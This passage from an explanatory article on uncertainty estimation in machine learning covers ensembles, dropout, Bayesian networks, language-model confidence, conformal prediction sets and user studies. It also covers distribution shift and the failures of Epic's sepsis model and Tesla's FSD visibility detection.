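| Elderly man on an unusual drug | 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The breakdown separates the first two patients, whom a doctor could not tell apart from "50%" alone, but the elderly man's case shows a weakness in the method. The networks' estimates for him range from 30% to 70%, which most doctors would call serious disagreement, but the epistemic figure is close to zero. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of these methods, reports that researchers have criticised the measure for missing this kind of disagreement and have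 proposed others that compare the networks in pairs.

Gillis and Trappenberg also warn that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention. The same variation can count as either, depending on the type of model and its inputs. If the hospital adds a blood test that separates sepsis from influenza, some of the "irreducible" uncertainty about the first man will disappear. Agreement among five networks also doesn't prove that their answer is right, because networks trained on the same records can all learn the same misleading shortcut, like the classifier that identified vehicles by their camouflage.

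Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't come to depend on a few of them. Developers normally turn dropout off when training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same patient's data through the network many times with different units switched off, and treat the results like predictions from the members of an ensemble. These predictions tend to be similar because they all come from variants of a single trained network, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, particularly on cases far from the training data. How much the predictions vary also depends on the share of units the developer chose to switch off.

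A Bayesian neural network has a range of plausible values for each weight where an ordinary network has one. The developer starts with a "prior", a probability distribution that describes which weights are plausible before the network has seen any data. Bayes' rule combines this with the training records to give a "posterior", which describes which weights are plausible afterwards. The prediction for a patient is the average over all possible sets of weights *w*, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability:

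p(*y* | *x*, *D*) = ∫ p(*y* | *x*, *w*) p(*w* | *D*) d*w*,

where *x* is the patient's data, *y* is the diagnosis and *D* is the training records. As the records grow, the posterior narrows around fewer sets of weights, and epistemic uncertainty shrinks.

This method has the strongest theoretical basis of these methods, but nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a neural network of useful size, as *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) notes. A common approximation stores a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, then draws several sets of weights at random and averages their predictions. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, such approximations have consistently done worse than deep ensembles in tests. The likely reason is that many quite different sets of weights fit the same data, and the separately trained networks in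 an ensemble find several of them, while the approximation only samples weights close to one.

| Method | Uncertainty it captures | Cost compared with one ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Corrects the overall level of confidence; does not separate the two kinds | Almost nothing, but needs extra cases with known answers |
| Deep ensemble of five | Both | Five times the training, storage and computing per case |
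| Monte Carlo dropout | Both, but tends to understate the epistemic part | Ordinary training; often 20 to 50 runs per case |
| Bayesian neural network (common approximation) | Both, but tends to understate the epistemic part | Twice as many numbers to train; several runs per case |

The computation needed varies with the task. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) points out that dropout needs no additional parameters and no change to training, so it takes less computation than the Bayesian approach. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) tested methods for tracing blood vessels in medical images and found little further benefit beyond 20 to 30 dropout runs. Its five-network ensemble took about four times as long per image as the dropout model. Dropout also tended to mark large areas as somewhat uncertain, whereas a doctor would want to know exactly where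 the tracing was wrong.

### Do the expensive methods give better estimates?

Deep ensembles have the best reputation. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard, but add that the advantage narrows once the developer has calibrated each network, and that a fair comparison should give every method the same computing budget. Recent comparisons show mixed results even without equal budgets.

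In *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), ensembles of four networks beat dropout on most measures when labelling the regions of an image, but they were slightly worse calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) tested networks that predict how a car's bumper beam deforms, which is faster than running a full physics simulation. An ensemble of ten networks predicted more accurately than a version of dropout that learned its own dropout rates. The dropout version needed only one round of training instead of ten, and its uncertainty bands contained the full simulation's result in all five test runs. But five runs are very few. If each counts as one trial, bands that contain the true result only 80% of the time would pass all five about a third of the time.

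A much larger comparison comes from eye screening. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, assembled more than 242,000 photographs of the retina from 32 datasets and tested uncertainty methods on three diseases. Besides dropout and ensembles they tried test-time augmentation, in which the program makes 20 slightly altered copies of a photograph, for example by rotating or cropping it, and averages the predictions. These are the ECEs for a general-purpose image network:

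| Disease | Single run | Dropout (50 runs) | Ensemble | Altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.257 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.183 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.063 |
| Glaucoma | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.164 | 0.059 |

Dropout and the ensemble hardly changed calibration. Using altered copies greatly improved calibration for glaucoma but worsened it for diabetic retinopathy. On a single run, a network trained with a method designed to improve calibration had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), meaning worse calibration, than the other two networks for all three diseases.

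The ensemble results are weak evidence about full deep ensembles, though, because Jebeli and colleagues trained only the last layer of each network five times and kept everything before it fixed. Gillis and Trappenberg note that members which share most of a network have limited room to differ. The finding that calibration and discrimination can move in opposite directions generalizes better. For macular degeneration, altered copies reduced the ECE of a network pretrained on retinal photographs from 0.276 to 0.173, but also reduced its AUROC from 0.883 to 0.810. A developer who tracked only calibration would therefore have adopted a change that made the network worse at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones.

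Jebeli and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere and that each disease and each model needs its own tests. They got better results with prediction sets, which list several possible answers and came close to their intended coverage across the settings tested.

### Uncertainty in language models

The methods so far assume a fixed list of answers, but a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can answer in any words. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and softmax gives a probability for every possible next token.

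The estimate that needs the least computation multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. This penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer comes out at 73% and a ten-token answer at 35%, though the longer one may be just as likely to be true. Averaging over the length reduces this problem, but a more basic one is that the result measures how likely the *wording* is. "The patient has sepsis" and "This is a case of sepsis" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so a model can give the diagnosis a high probability overall and each sentence a low one.

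A second approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and check whether the answers agree. This requires only the text of the answers, so a hospital can use it on a commercial model whose internal probabilities are hidden. But a program that compares the texts word for word will count rephrased answers as disagreement.

Semantic entropy, which Gillis and Trappenberg trace to work by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning. Another language model checks each pair of answers, and two answers go in the same group if each implies the other. The program then calculates the entropy across the groups. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, and eight mean sepsis while two mean influenza. Counted separately, the answers have an entropy of 3.3 bits, the maximum for ten answers. Grouping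 them by meaning lowers the entropy to 0.7 bits, which reflects the real disagreement. This example requires ten answers to one question, plus up to 90 checks if the program compares every pair in both directions. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method can detect invented facts reliably. It cannot detect an error that the model makes every time, since ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero.

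The last approach is to ask the model to state its confidence, either as a number or in words such as "probably". Developers can check a number against outcomes, but they must first give a word like "probably" a numerical meaning, and operators may not read it as the developers intended. The stated confidence is generated text, so it need not match the token probabilities or the agreement between repeated answers. Gillis and Trappenberg describe such self-reports as easy to obtain but fragile. Their calibration varies widely with how the question is worded and gets worse on unfamiliar kinds of question.

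Researchers can also build ensembles of language models, but Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that in very large models the supposedly independent members can behave almost alike, which hides epistemic uncertainty. They consider most uncertainty scores for language models to be rules of thumb. Researchers have shown that the scores tend to correlate with errors, but a score that works for one model and subject is not guaranteed to work for another.

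### How well do current models rate their own answers?

The most recent broad test of the confidence that AI agents state in their own work is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Agents are language models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents worked on 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded.

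Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, after many earlier ones did badly. The Claude models were particularly well calibrated on both benchmarks, GAIA and a set of customer service tasks. Discrimination, here the ability to rate successes higher than failures, has generally improved on the customer service tasks but not clearly on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

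This matters more than the progress on calibration to a person deciding which answers to check, because even a perfectly calibrated agent can't help them find failures if it reports the same confidence every time. Calibration and discrimination were also somewhat worse on GAIA's harder tasks, where users are likely to need them most.

None of these tasks was safety-critical, and the researchers asked for confidence in only one way, so the results may not carry over to a model that advises doctors. The customer service benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. The remaining 26 leave few tasks in each confidence bin. Rabanser and colleagues compared the two versions and found that measured predictability, especially calibration, was better without the faulty tasks, because an agent that confidently solves a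 task appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong. A sepsis program would appear overconfident for the same reason if hospital records listed some septic patients as having influenza.

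## What does a prediction set guarantee, and does it help people decide?

Conformal prediction gives an operator a list of possible answers, called a prediction set, whereas most programs give one answer and a percentage. The length of the list varies from case to case so that a chosen share of the lists, called the coverage, contains the true answer. The coverage might be set at 90%, for example. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, trace the method to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues and describe its common form, split conformal prediction, which works with any model that scores its possible answers.

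### Building a set from 19 patients

Suppose the sepsis program again chooses between sepsis, influenza and dehydration, and the hospital wants at most 10% of the program's prediction sets to leave out the true diagnosis. The developer works in four steps.

1. She takes 19 patients whose diagnoses the hospital has confirmed and whose records played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
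2. She runs the program on each of them and calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program gave to the *true* diagnosis. If a patient had influenza and the program gave influenza 73%, the score is 0.27. The less probability the program gave to the truth, the higher the score.
3. She sorts the 19 scores and takes the 18th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, she works out the score that each diagnosis would have if it were the true one. Every diagnosis with a score at or below the threshold goes into the set.

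Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.61, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.94. The threshold is then 0.85. The new patient is the 60-year-old man with a fever.

| Diagnosis | Program's probability | Score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 80% | 0.20 | Yes |
| Influenza | 18% | 0.82 | Yes |
| Dehydration | 2% | 0.98 | No |

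The doctor sees "sepsis or influenza", which includes the diagnosis she suspected. The set would contain only sepsis for a patient with a 95% estimated probability of it, and all three diagnoses for a patient whose estimated probabilities were 40%, 35% and 25%. A longer set indicates more uncertainty.

With *n* calibration cases and an error rate of *α*, the threshold is the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is the 18th smallest score, since 20 × 0.9 = 18.

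### Why 90% of the sets contain the truth

The guarantee is

P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *X* is the new patient's data, *Y* is the true diagnosis and *C*(*X*) is the set. The proof only requires counting. The new patient's true diagnosis has a score too, although nobody knows yet which diagnosis it is. Put that score in line with the 19 others, from smallest to largest. If the new patient comes from the same source as the calibration patients, her score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places. In places 1 to 18, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true diagnosis. In places 19 and 20, it is above the threshold and the set misses. The chance of success is 18 in 20, or 90%.

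This also explains the *n* + 1. Using *n* would mean picking the 17th smallest score, since 90% of 19 is about 17, and the chance would then be only 17 in 20, or 85%.

The guarantee holds even if the network is overconfident or useless, though a worse network produces longer sets. High coverage alone doesn't make sets useful. For example, a program that listed all three diagnoses for a random 90% of patients and none for the rest would have exactly 90% coverage.

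The number of calibration cases limits how low the error rate can go. With 19 calibration cases and an error rate of 1%, the formula requires the 20th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the method has to put every diagnosis in every set. A 1% error rate needs at least 99 calibration cases.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration patients and possible next patients. With only 19 calibration cases, actual coverage depends heavily on which cases are used. Suppose many hospitals each calibrate the program on 19 of their own patients. A hospital's actual coverage will be below *c* if at least 18 of its 19 scores fall in the lowest share *c* of all possible scores. The probability of this is 19*c*¹⁸(1 − *c*) + *c*¹⁹. For *c* = 80%, that is 8%, so at about one hospital in 12 the sets would leave out the correct answer more than a fifth of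 the time. With 1,000 calibration cases each, about 95% of hospitals would have coverage between 88% and 92%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that inexperienced clinicians may rely on too few calibration cases because the guarantee holds for any number.

Even with plenty of calibration cases, the guarantee does not apply to any individual patient. As with a calibrated percentage, coverage can also be right overall but wrong for a particular group. If the sets contained the true diagnosis for 20 of 50 new mothers and 880 of 950 other patients, coverage would be 90% overall but only 40% for new mothers. Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. A developer can guarantee 90% coverage for groups defined in advance, but that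 takes more data.

Explanations of the method often blur this. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) says of an example set that "the disease is either B or D with 95% probability". A doctor would naturally read that as a statement about her patient, whose own chance of having B or D could be higher or much lower.

Rare diagnoses can drop out of the sets in the same way. If 1 patient in 100 has meningitis, the sets could omit it every time and still reach 90%, as long as they contain the correct diagnosis for 91% of the other patients. Setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis can prevent this, but at a 10% error rate, any diagnosis with fewer than nine calibration cases must then go into every set. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, found that developers had to choose between short sets with poor coverage of rare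 classes and extremely long sets that cover them.

One of Ding and colleagues' compromises divides the model's probability for each class by how common the class is. Suppose the model gives a probability of 4% to a diagnosis that 0.5% of patients have, and 18% to one that 30% of patients have. The first would score 8 and the second 0.6, so the rare diagnosis would enter the set first. This method keeps the overall guarantee but does not guarantee coverage for any particular rare diagnosis. They tested it on photographs of plants and animals, though they give aggressive cancer as an example of a rare class that matters more than the common ones.

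Severe errors raise a similar problem, because there may be too few severe cases to show that the error rate is low. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method that builds prediction sets to limit severe errors in doctors' actions, then tests whether the data support a claim about how rare those errors are. Across three kinds of medical image, the data supported an overall limit of 5% on the error rate for two and a limit of 1% for none. A 1% limit is harder to support because a hospital needs 299 severe cases without a single error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, compared with 59 for 5%.

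The counting argument requires exchangeable data, meaning that shuffling the 20 patients would not change the probability of the data. If the developer calibrates in July and the hospital uses the program during a January influenza epidemic, the new patient's score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the line. Some methods adjust the threshold as the data change, but they need extra assumptions or a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses.

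### Do people make better decisions with sets?

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) used stored records to test models that classify cancers. When a model's top answer was wrong, the prediction set still contained the right answer 79.7% of the time. In one breast cancer case, the set included subtypes with different levels of HER2, a protein that some drugs target, which indicated that the patient needed more laboratory tests before treatment. But a doctor still has to pick the right answer from the set, and only experiments with people can show whether sets help with that.

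Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) report the most favourable experiment in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. They randomly assigned 450 members of the public to one of three tasks: recognising an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list, so the main difference was that conformal sets varied in length and were shorter on average.

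| Task | Model's top answer right | Average length of conformal set | Set contained the truth | Gain in accuracy over three fixed answers (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 94.1% | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 91.8% | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 98.2% | 0.7 |

People with conformal sets were significantly more accurate than both other groups in all three tasks, but not consistently faster. Most of the benefit came from sets with a single answer. New participants who were given longer sets in the emotion task, with the same target coverage, were 56.9% accurate, compared with 59.1% for those given the original sets.

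That 59.1% is below the model's own score of 67.2%. The model alone also did better than people with sets on the names task. The objects task was the only one where people with sets did better than both the model alone and people without sets. Even there, people with sets tended to do worse than people without them on objects that the model recognised poorly, such as buckets and batteries.

Participants chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as it contained the truth, for example 92% of the time on the emotions task. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the sets' varying length may have shown people when to trust them. But matching averages do not show that people knew when to trust the sets, because they may have chosen answers outside a set when it contained the truth. Similarly, someone who accepts 80 of 100 recommendations from an adviser who is right 80 times may not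 have accepted the 80 correct ones.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) got more mixed results with a harder task. They asked 600 Americans to label 16 images each, choosing from 1,000 labels. A quarter of the images resembled those the model had trained on. They had corrupted the rest with blur, frost or snow, so the guarantee no longer applied. One group had no AI, and the others saw the model's top answer, its ten most likely answers, or a conformal set sorted by the model's confidence. The conformal set was the only display without confidence scores.

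| Images | No AI | Top answer | Ten answers | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 41% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Corrupted and hard, sets of about 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Corrupted and hard, sets of about 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The overall difference between the three displays is small and depends on the mix of images the researchers chose. On corrupted images that were still easy for the model to classify, people shown sets labelled 79.5% correctly, compared with 89.6% for people shown only the top answer. Sets did best on hard images, but people who had about 91 labels to look through did no better than people with no AI.

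People were less accurate with longer sets on normal images too. On hard normal images, they were right 74.2% of the time with sets of about 8 labels and 52.8% of the time with sets of about 51. The images also differed in difficulty, so set length may not explain the whole gap. When people with sets mislabelled a normal image, the set had included the right label 60% of the time.

The good results on hard corrupted images depended on the sets growing long enough to include the correct answer. In the experiment, 90% of the sets still contained it, although nothing guaranteed that. With a different kind of corruption, coverage might fall, and people might then search a long list that does not contain the answer.

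### Should the operator have to choose from the set?

If people often overlook or reject a right answer in the set, a designer could forbid them to choose anything else. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez tested this in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), with 2,751 people who made 194,407 choices about everyday images in 16 categories. The strict version required people to pick from the set, while the lenient version also let them choose "Other" and give a different answer. Working alone, people were right 76.0% of the time, and the model was right 84.8% of the time. People were consistently more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one across the useful range of error rates.

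A low error rate gives long prediction sets, which rarely omit the right answer but are harder to choose from. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez therefore searched for the error rate at which people made the most correct choices. To save time, they assumed that someone who picks the right answer from a long set would also have picked it from a shorter set that contained it. Under this assumption, one choice gives information about many error rates.

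The strict version is dangerous because it forces a person to be wrong whenever the set omits the correct answer. If the doctor correctly recognises meningitis but the set contains only sepsis and influenza, the software goes beyond giving advice and stops her from recording that diagnosis. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compare their system to automation that prevents pilots from taking certain actions.

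*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) counts the cases in which a person would have been right alone but was wrong because they had to choose from the prediction set. It shows how to keep the rate of such cases below a chosen limit, and finds that doing so can reduce overall accuracy. The distinction between this harm and overall accuracy matters in safety-critical work, because a hospital might not accept a system that adds ten correct diagnoses but causes three errors its doctors would not have made alone.

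None of these experiments involved professionals doing their own work. Everyday images are a poor substitute for medical cases, where the doctor can also examine the patient. Published trials of conformal sets with clinicians, pilots or plant operators are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) leaves a randomised trial with radiologists to future work. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, studied how several people might choose from a set together, but simulated the choices from labels people gave in earlier studies.

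### What should a doctor do with "sepsis or influenza"?

Hullman and colleagues raise a more basic objection to prediction sets. A set does not indicate which of its members is more likely, so there is no single best way to use it. The doctor can't use it to weigh the harm of each possible error, as she could with an accurate probability. A second patient with 16% for sepsis and 82% for influenza would get the same set as the man with 80% and 18%. At the earlier threshold of 20% for the last intensive care bed, only the man qualifies, but the doctor couldn't tell this from the sets.

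Hullman and colleagues list several strategies people might adopt. Suppose that before the doctor sees the man's prediction set, she puts his chance of sepsis at 10%, influenza at 70% and dehydration at 20%.

| What she does with the set | Probability of sepsis she acts on | Gives him the bed? |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up how many past patients with this set had sepsis (say 60%) | 60% | Yes |
| Divides 90% between the diagnoses in the set, in proportion to her own estimates | 11% | No |
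| Treats the diagnoses in the set as equally likely | 50% | Yes |
| Prepares for the worst diagnosis in the set | Acts as if he has sepsis | Yes |

The first strategy is the best of those that use only the set, but few hospitals could give her the figure. The second assumes the 90% applies to this patient, which the guarantee does not support. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment reported forming their own view and then checking whether it was in the set, while others used the set to limit what they considered.

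A designer can answer part of the objection by sorting the set by probability, as Zhang and colleagues did. But the guarantee covers only which answers are in the set, not their order, so the doctor would again depend on the model's percentages. As Hullman and colleagues acknowledge, those percentages are also limited to the information the model has. If the doctor has noticed a rash that was not in the program's input, even a well-calibrated 80% is not the right probability for her to act on.

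### Guarding against the worst case

A month before that paper appeared, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, had identified a kind of decision-maker for whom sets are the right form of advice. Calibrated probabilities suit someone who wants the best result on average. Kiyani and colleagues consider someone who wants a result that is at least tolerable in nearly every case. Formally, this person chooses an action *a* and a floor *ν* so that

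P(*u*(*a*(*X*), *Y*) ≥ *ν*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *u* measures how good the result is, and makes the floor as high as possible on average. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a well-designed prediction set contains all the information this person needs. The best rule is to find the worst result that each action could have among the answers in the set, then take the action whose worst result is least bad.

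We assumed earlier that missing sepsis does 20 times as much harm as unnecessary treatment. If the set is "sepsis or influenza", treating the man does at most 1 unit of harm and sending him home does up to 20, so the doctor treats him. If the set is "influenza or dehydration", treatment could do 1 unit of harm and sending him home would do none, so she sends him home. Over many patients, at least 90% will suffer no more harm than the worst case she considered.

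This result only partly answers Hullman and colleagues, who cite it themselves and add that such caution may not suit every use. The rule is the best response to any set if the decision-maker knows only the set's coverage. But the best sets for this purpose depend on how harmful each error is, so the developer has to know the harms in advance. Cutting off a list of scores at one threshold, as in the example with 19 patients, does not always produce the best sets. The guarantee also puts no limit on the harm in the remaining 10% of cases. If 1,000 patients come in and 30 have sepsis that their sets omit, the rule could send all 30 home and the guarantee would still hold.

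The approach suits decisions in which one possible answer is far worse than the others and a cautious action does little harm whichever answer is true. A doctor who assesses skin photographs remotely can refer a patient to a specialist if the set includes melanoma. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described similar uses, such as ruling out a condition that would make a drug dangerous. In aviation, a pilot could carry enough fuel to reach another airport if the set of possible conditions at the destination includes fog. A plant operator could pause a batch if the possible causes of a pressure rise include a runaway reaction, provided that pausing is itself safe. In each case the set must rarely omit the dangerous answer, which may require an error rate far below 10% and many more calibration cases.

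The worst-case rule works badly when caution for one person harms another. The 20% threshold for the last intensive care bed came from counting a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. The patient with a 16% probability of sepsis is below that threshold, so he should not get the bed. But the worst-case rule is based only on the harms, 4 units for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm, so under it he gets the bed even if a patient with an 80% probability is waiting. An air traffic controller has the same difficulty when turning one aircraft away from a possible conflict would send it towards another.

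## When do uncertainty estimates fail, and when should the system give no advice?

Temperature scaling, ensembles and prediction sets all use past cases to estimate how uncertain a new prediction is. If the new cases differ from those the model was built and tested on, the estimates can be badly wrong and still look as confident as before. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

### How conditions change

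Moving a program to a new population can make its probability estimates inaccurate. Suppose 24% of emergency patients at one hospital have sepsis, and a sepsis program's estimate of 80% is accurate there. A second hospital, where only 6% have sepsis, installs the same program. Septic patients' readings are distributed the same way at both hospitals, and so are other patients' readings. At the first hospital, the odds of sepsis are 24 to 76 before considering the readings and 80 to 20 afterwards, so the readings multiply the odds by about 12.7. At the second, the same readings multiply odds of 6 to 94 by 12.7, which gives a probability of about 45%, but the program still shows 80%. Its AUROC is the same at both hospitals, so testing discrimination alone would not reveal the problem.

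Equipment and practice change too, and it is hard to guess which changes matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models* (2025) looked for shifts in hospital records. Its monitoring method detected a shift when a hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, but not when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of a test for heart damage. Models built at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but not the other way around.

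Slow changes over the years can add up to more errors. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care records from 2008–2010 to patients admitted in 2017–2019. In every 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed about one more case and raised about seven more false alarms than it had for patients from 2008–2010.

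Sometimes conditions go beyond anything in the records. AI weather models learn from a few decades of past weather. Physics-based models solve equations of atmospheric motion, which apply in the same way when a record is broken. Some researchers concluded in 2026 that AI models underestimate record-breaking extremes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (2026) disputes this for AI models that forecast a range of outcomes. It found that these models were well calibrated for extreme heat and missed far fewer records than the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports a similar advantage across most of the weather variables it examined.

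*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to how forecasts are scored. The physics-based model in that study predicts records far more often than the AI models do, so it tends to score better when researchers look only at days when a record was broken. A model that predicted a record every day would get a perfect score on that test. The AI models generally score better when false alarms count for more than misses. All the models contained similar information and differed mainly in calibration. Unfamiliar conditions are therefore a reason to test a model's estimates, and the test has to include days when no record was broken.

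### The Epic sepsis model

One of the best-documented failures involves a sepsis program released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the program, which gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUROC was 0.63, though Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), but only about 12% of those involved sepsis. It added little to what doctors already knew, since it identified only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

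Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the gap between claimed and measured accuracy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic defined sepsis as whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The program therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a different definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician intervened. Singh says that Epic's analysis was not wrong. But it measured how well the program did a task of little use to doctors, so distribution shift explains only part of the failure.

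COVID-19 brought a more obvious shift in the patients that sepsis models monitored. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

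In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use at four US health systems. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it without local tuning at three hospitals around Boston, where it ran without showing clinicians its scores.

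| | Version 1, Michigan | Version 2, four health systems | Version 2, Boston area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital visits | 38,455 | 227,091 | 31,951 |
| Visits with sepsis | 7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| AUROC per visit | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.86 |
| Septic patients flagged | 33% | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 62% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13–26% | 14.5% |

The studies defined sepsis differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. But the four health systems also ran version 1 in the background, and version 2 performed better at all four. To catch 60% of septic patients, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or get far too many alerts.

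The AUROCs in the table also overstate how well the scores perform. A patient gets dozens of scores during a stay, but a per-visit analysis keeps only the highest. For septic patients, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, which ignores earlier false alarms. When they instead judged the scores hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The four health systems got higher AUROCs for individual scores, 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis in the next 12 hours, perhaps because of the local tuning. But their alerts were no more precise. Staff would have had to investigate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in that period.

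Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, hardly better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the muting then hides the later, useful alert. A hospital that adds muting therefore needs to test the program again with muting switched on. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used version 1 of the program.

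### Tesla's visibility detector

A current case outside medicine is Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD). It steers the car rather than only giving advice, but the driver must supervise it and take over when it fails. The car relies on cameras, and a separate function is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired them and warn the driver that FSD can no longer be relied on.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine incidents, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect the impaired visibility or warn the driver until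 immediately before impact. Tesla updated FSD after the death, but the update would have made a difference in only three of the nine incidents.

The failure rate cannot be calculated from these nine crashes, because nobody has published how often the function worked. The true number of crashes may also be higher, because the regulator found that limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

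### What monitoring can detect

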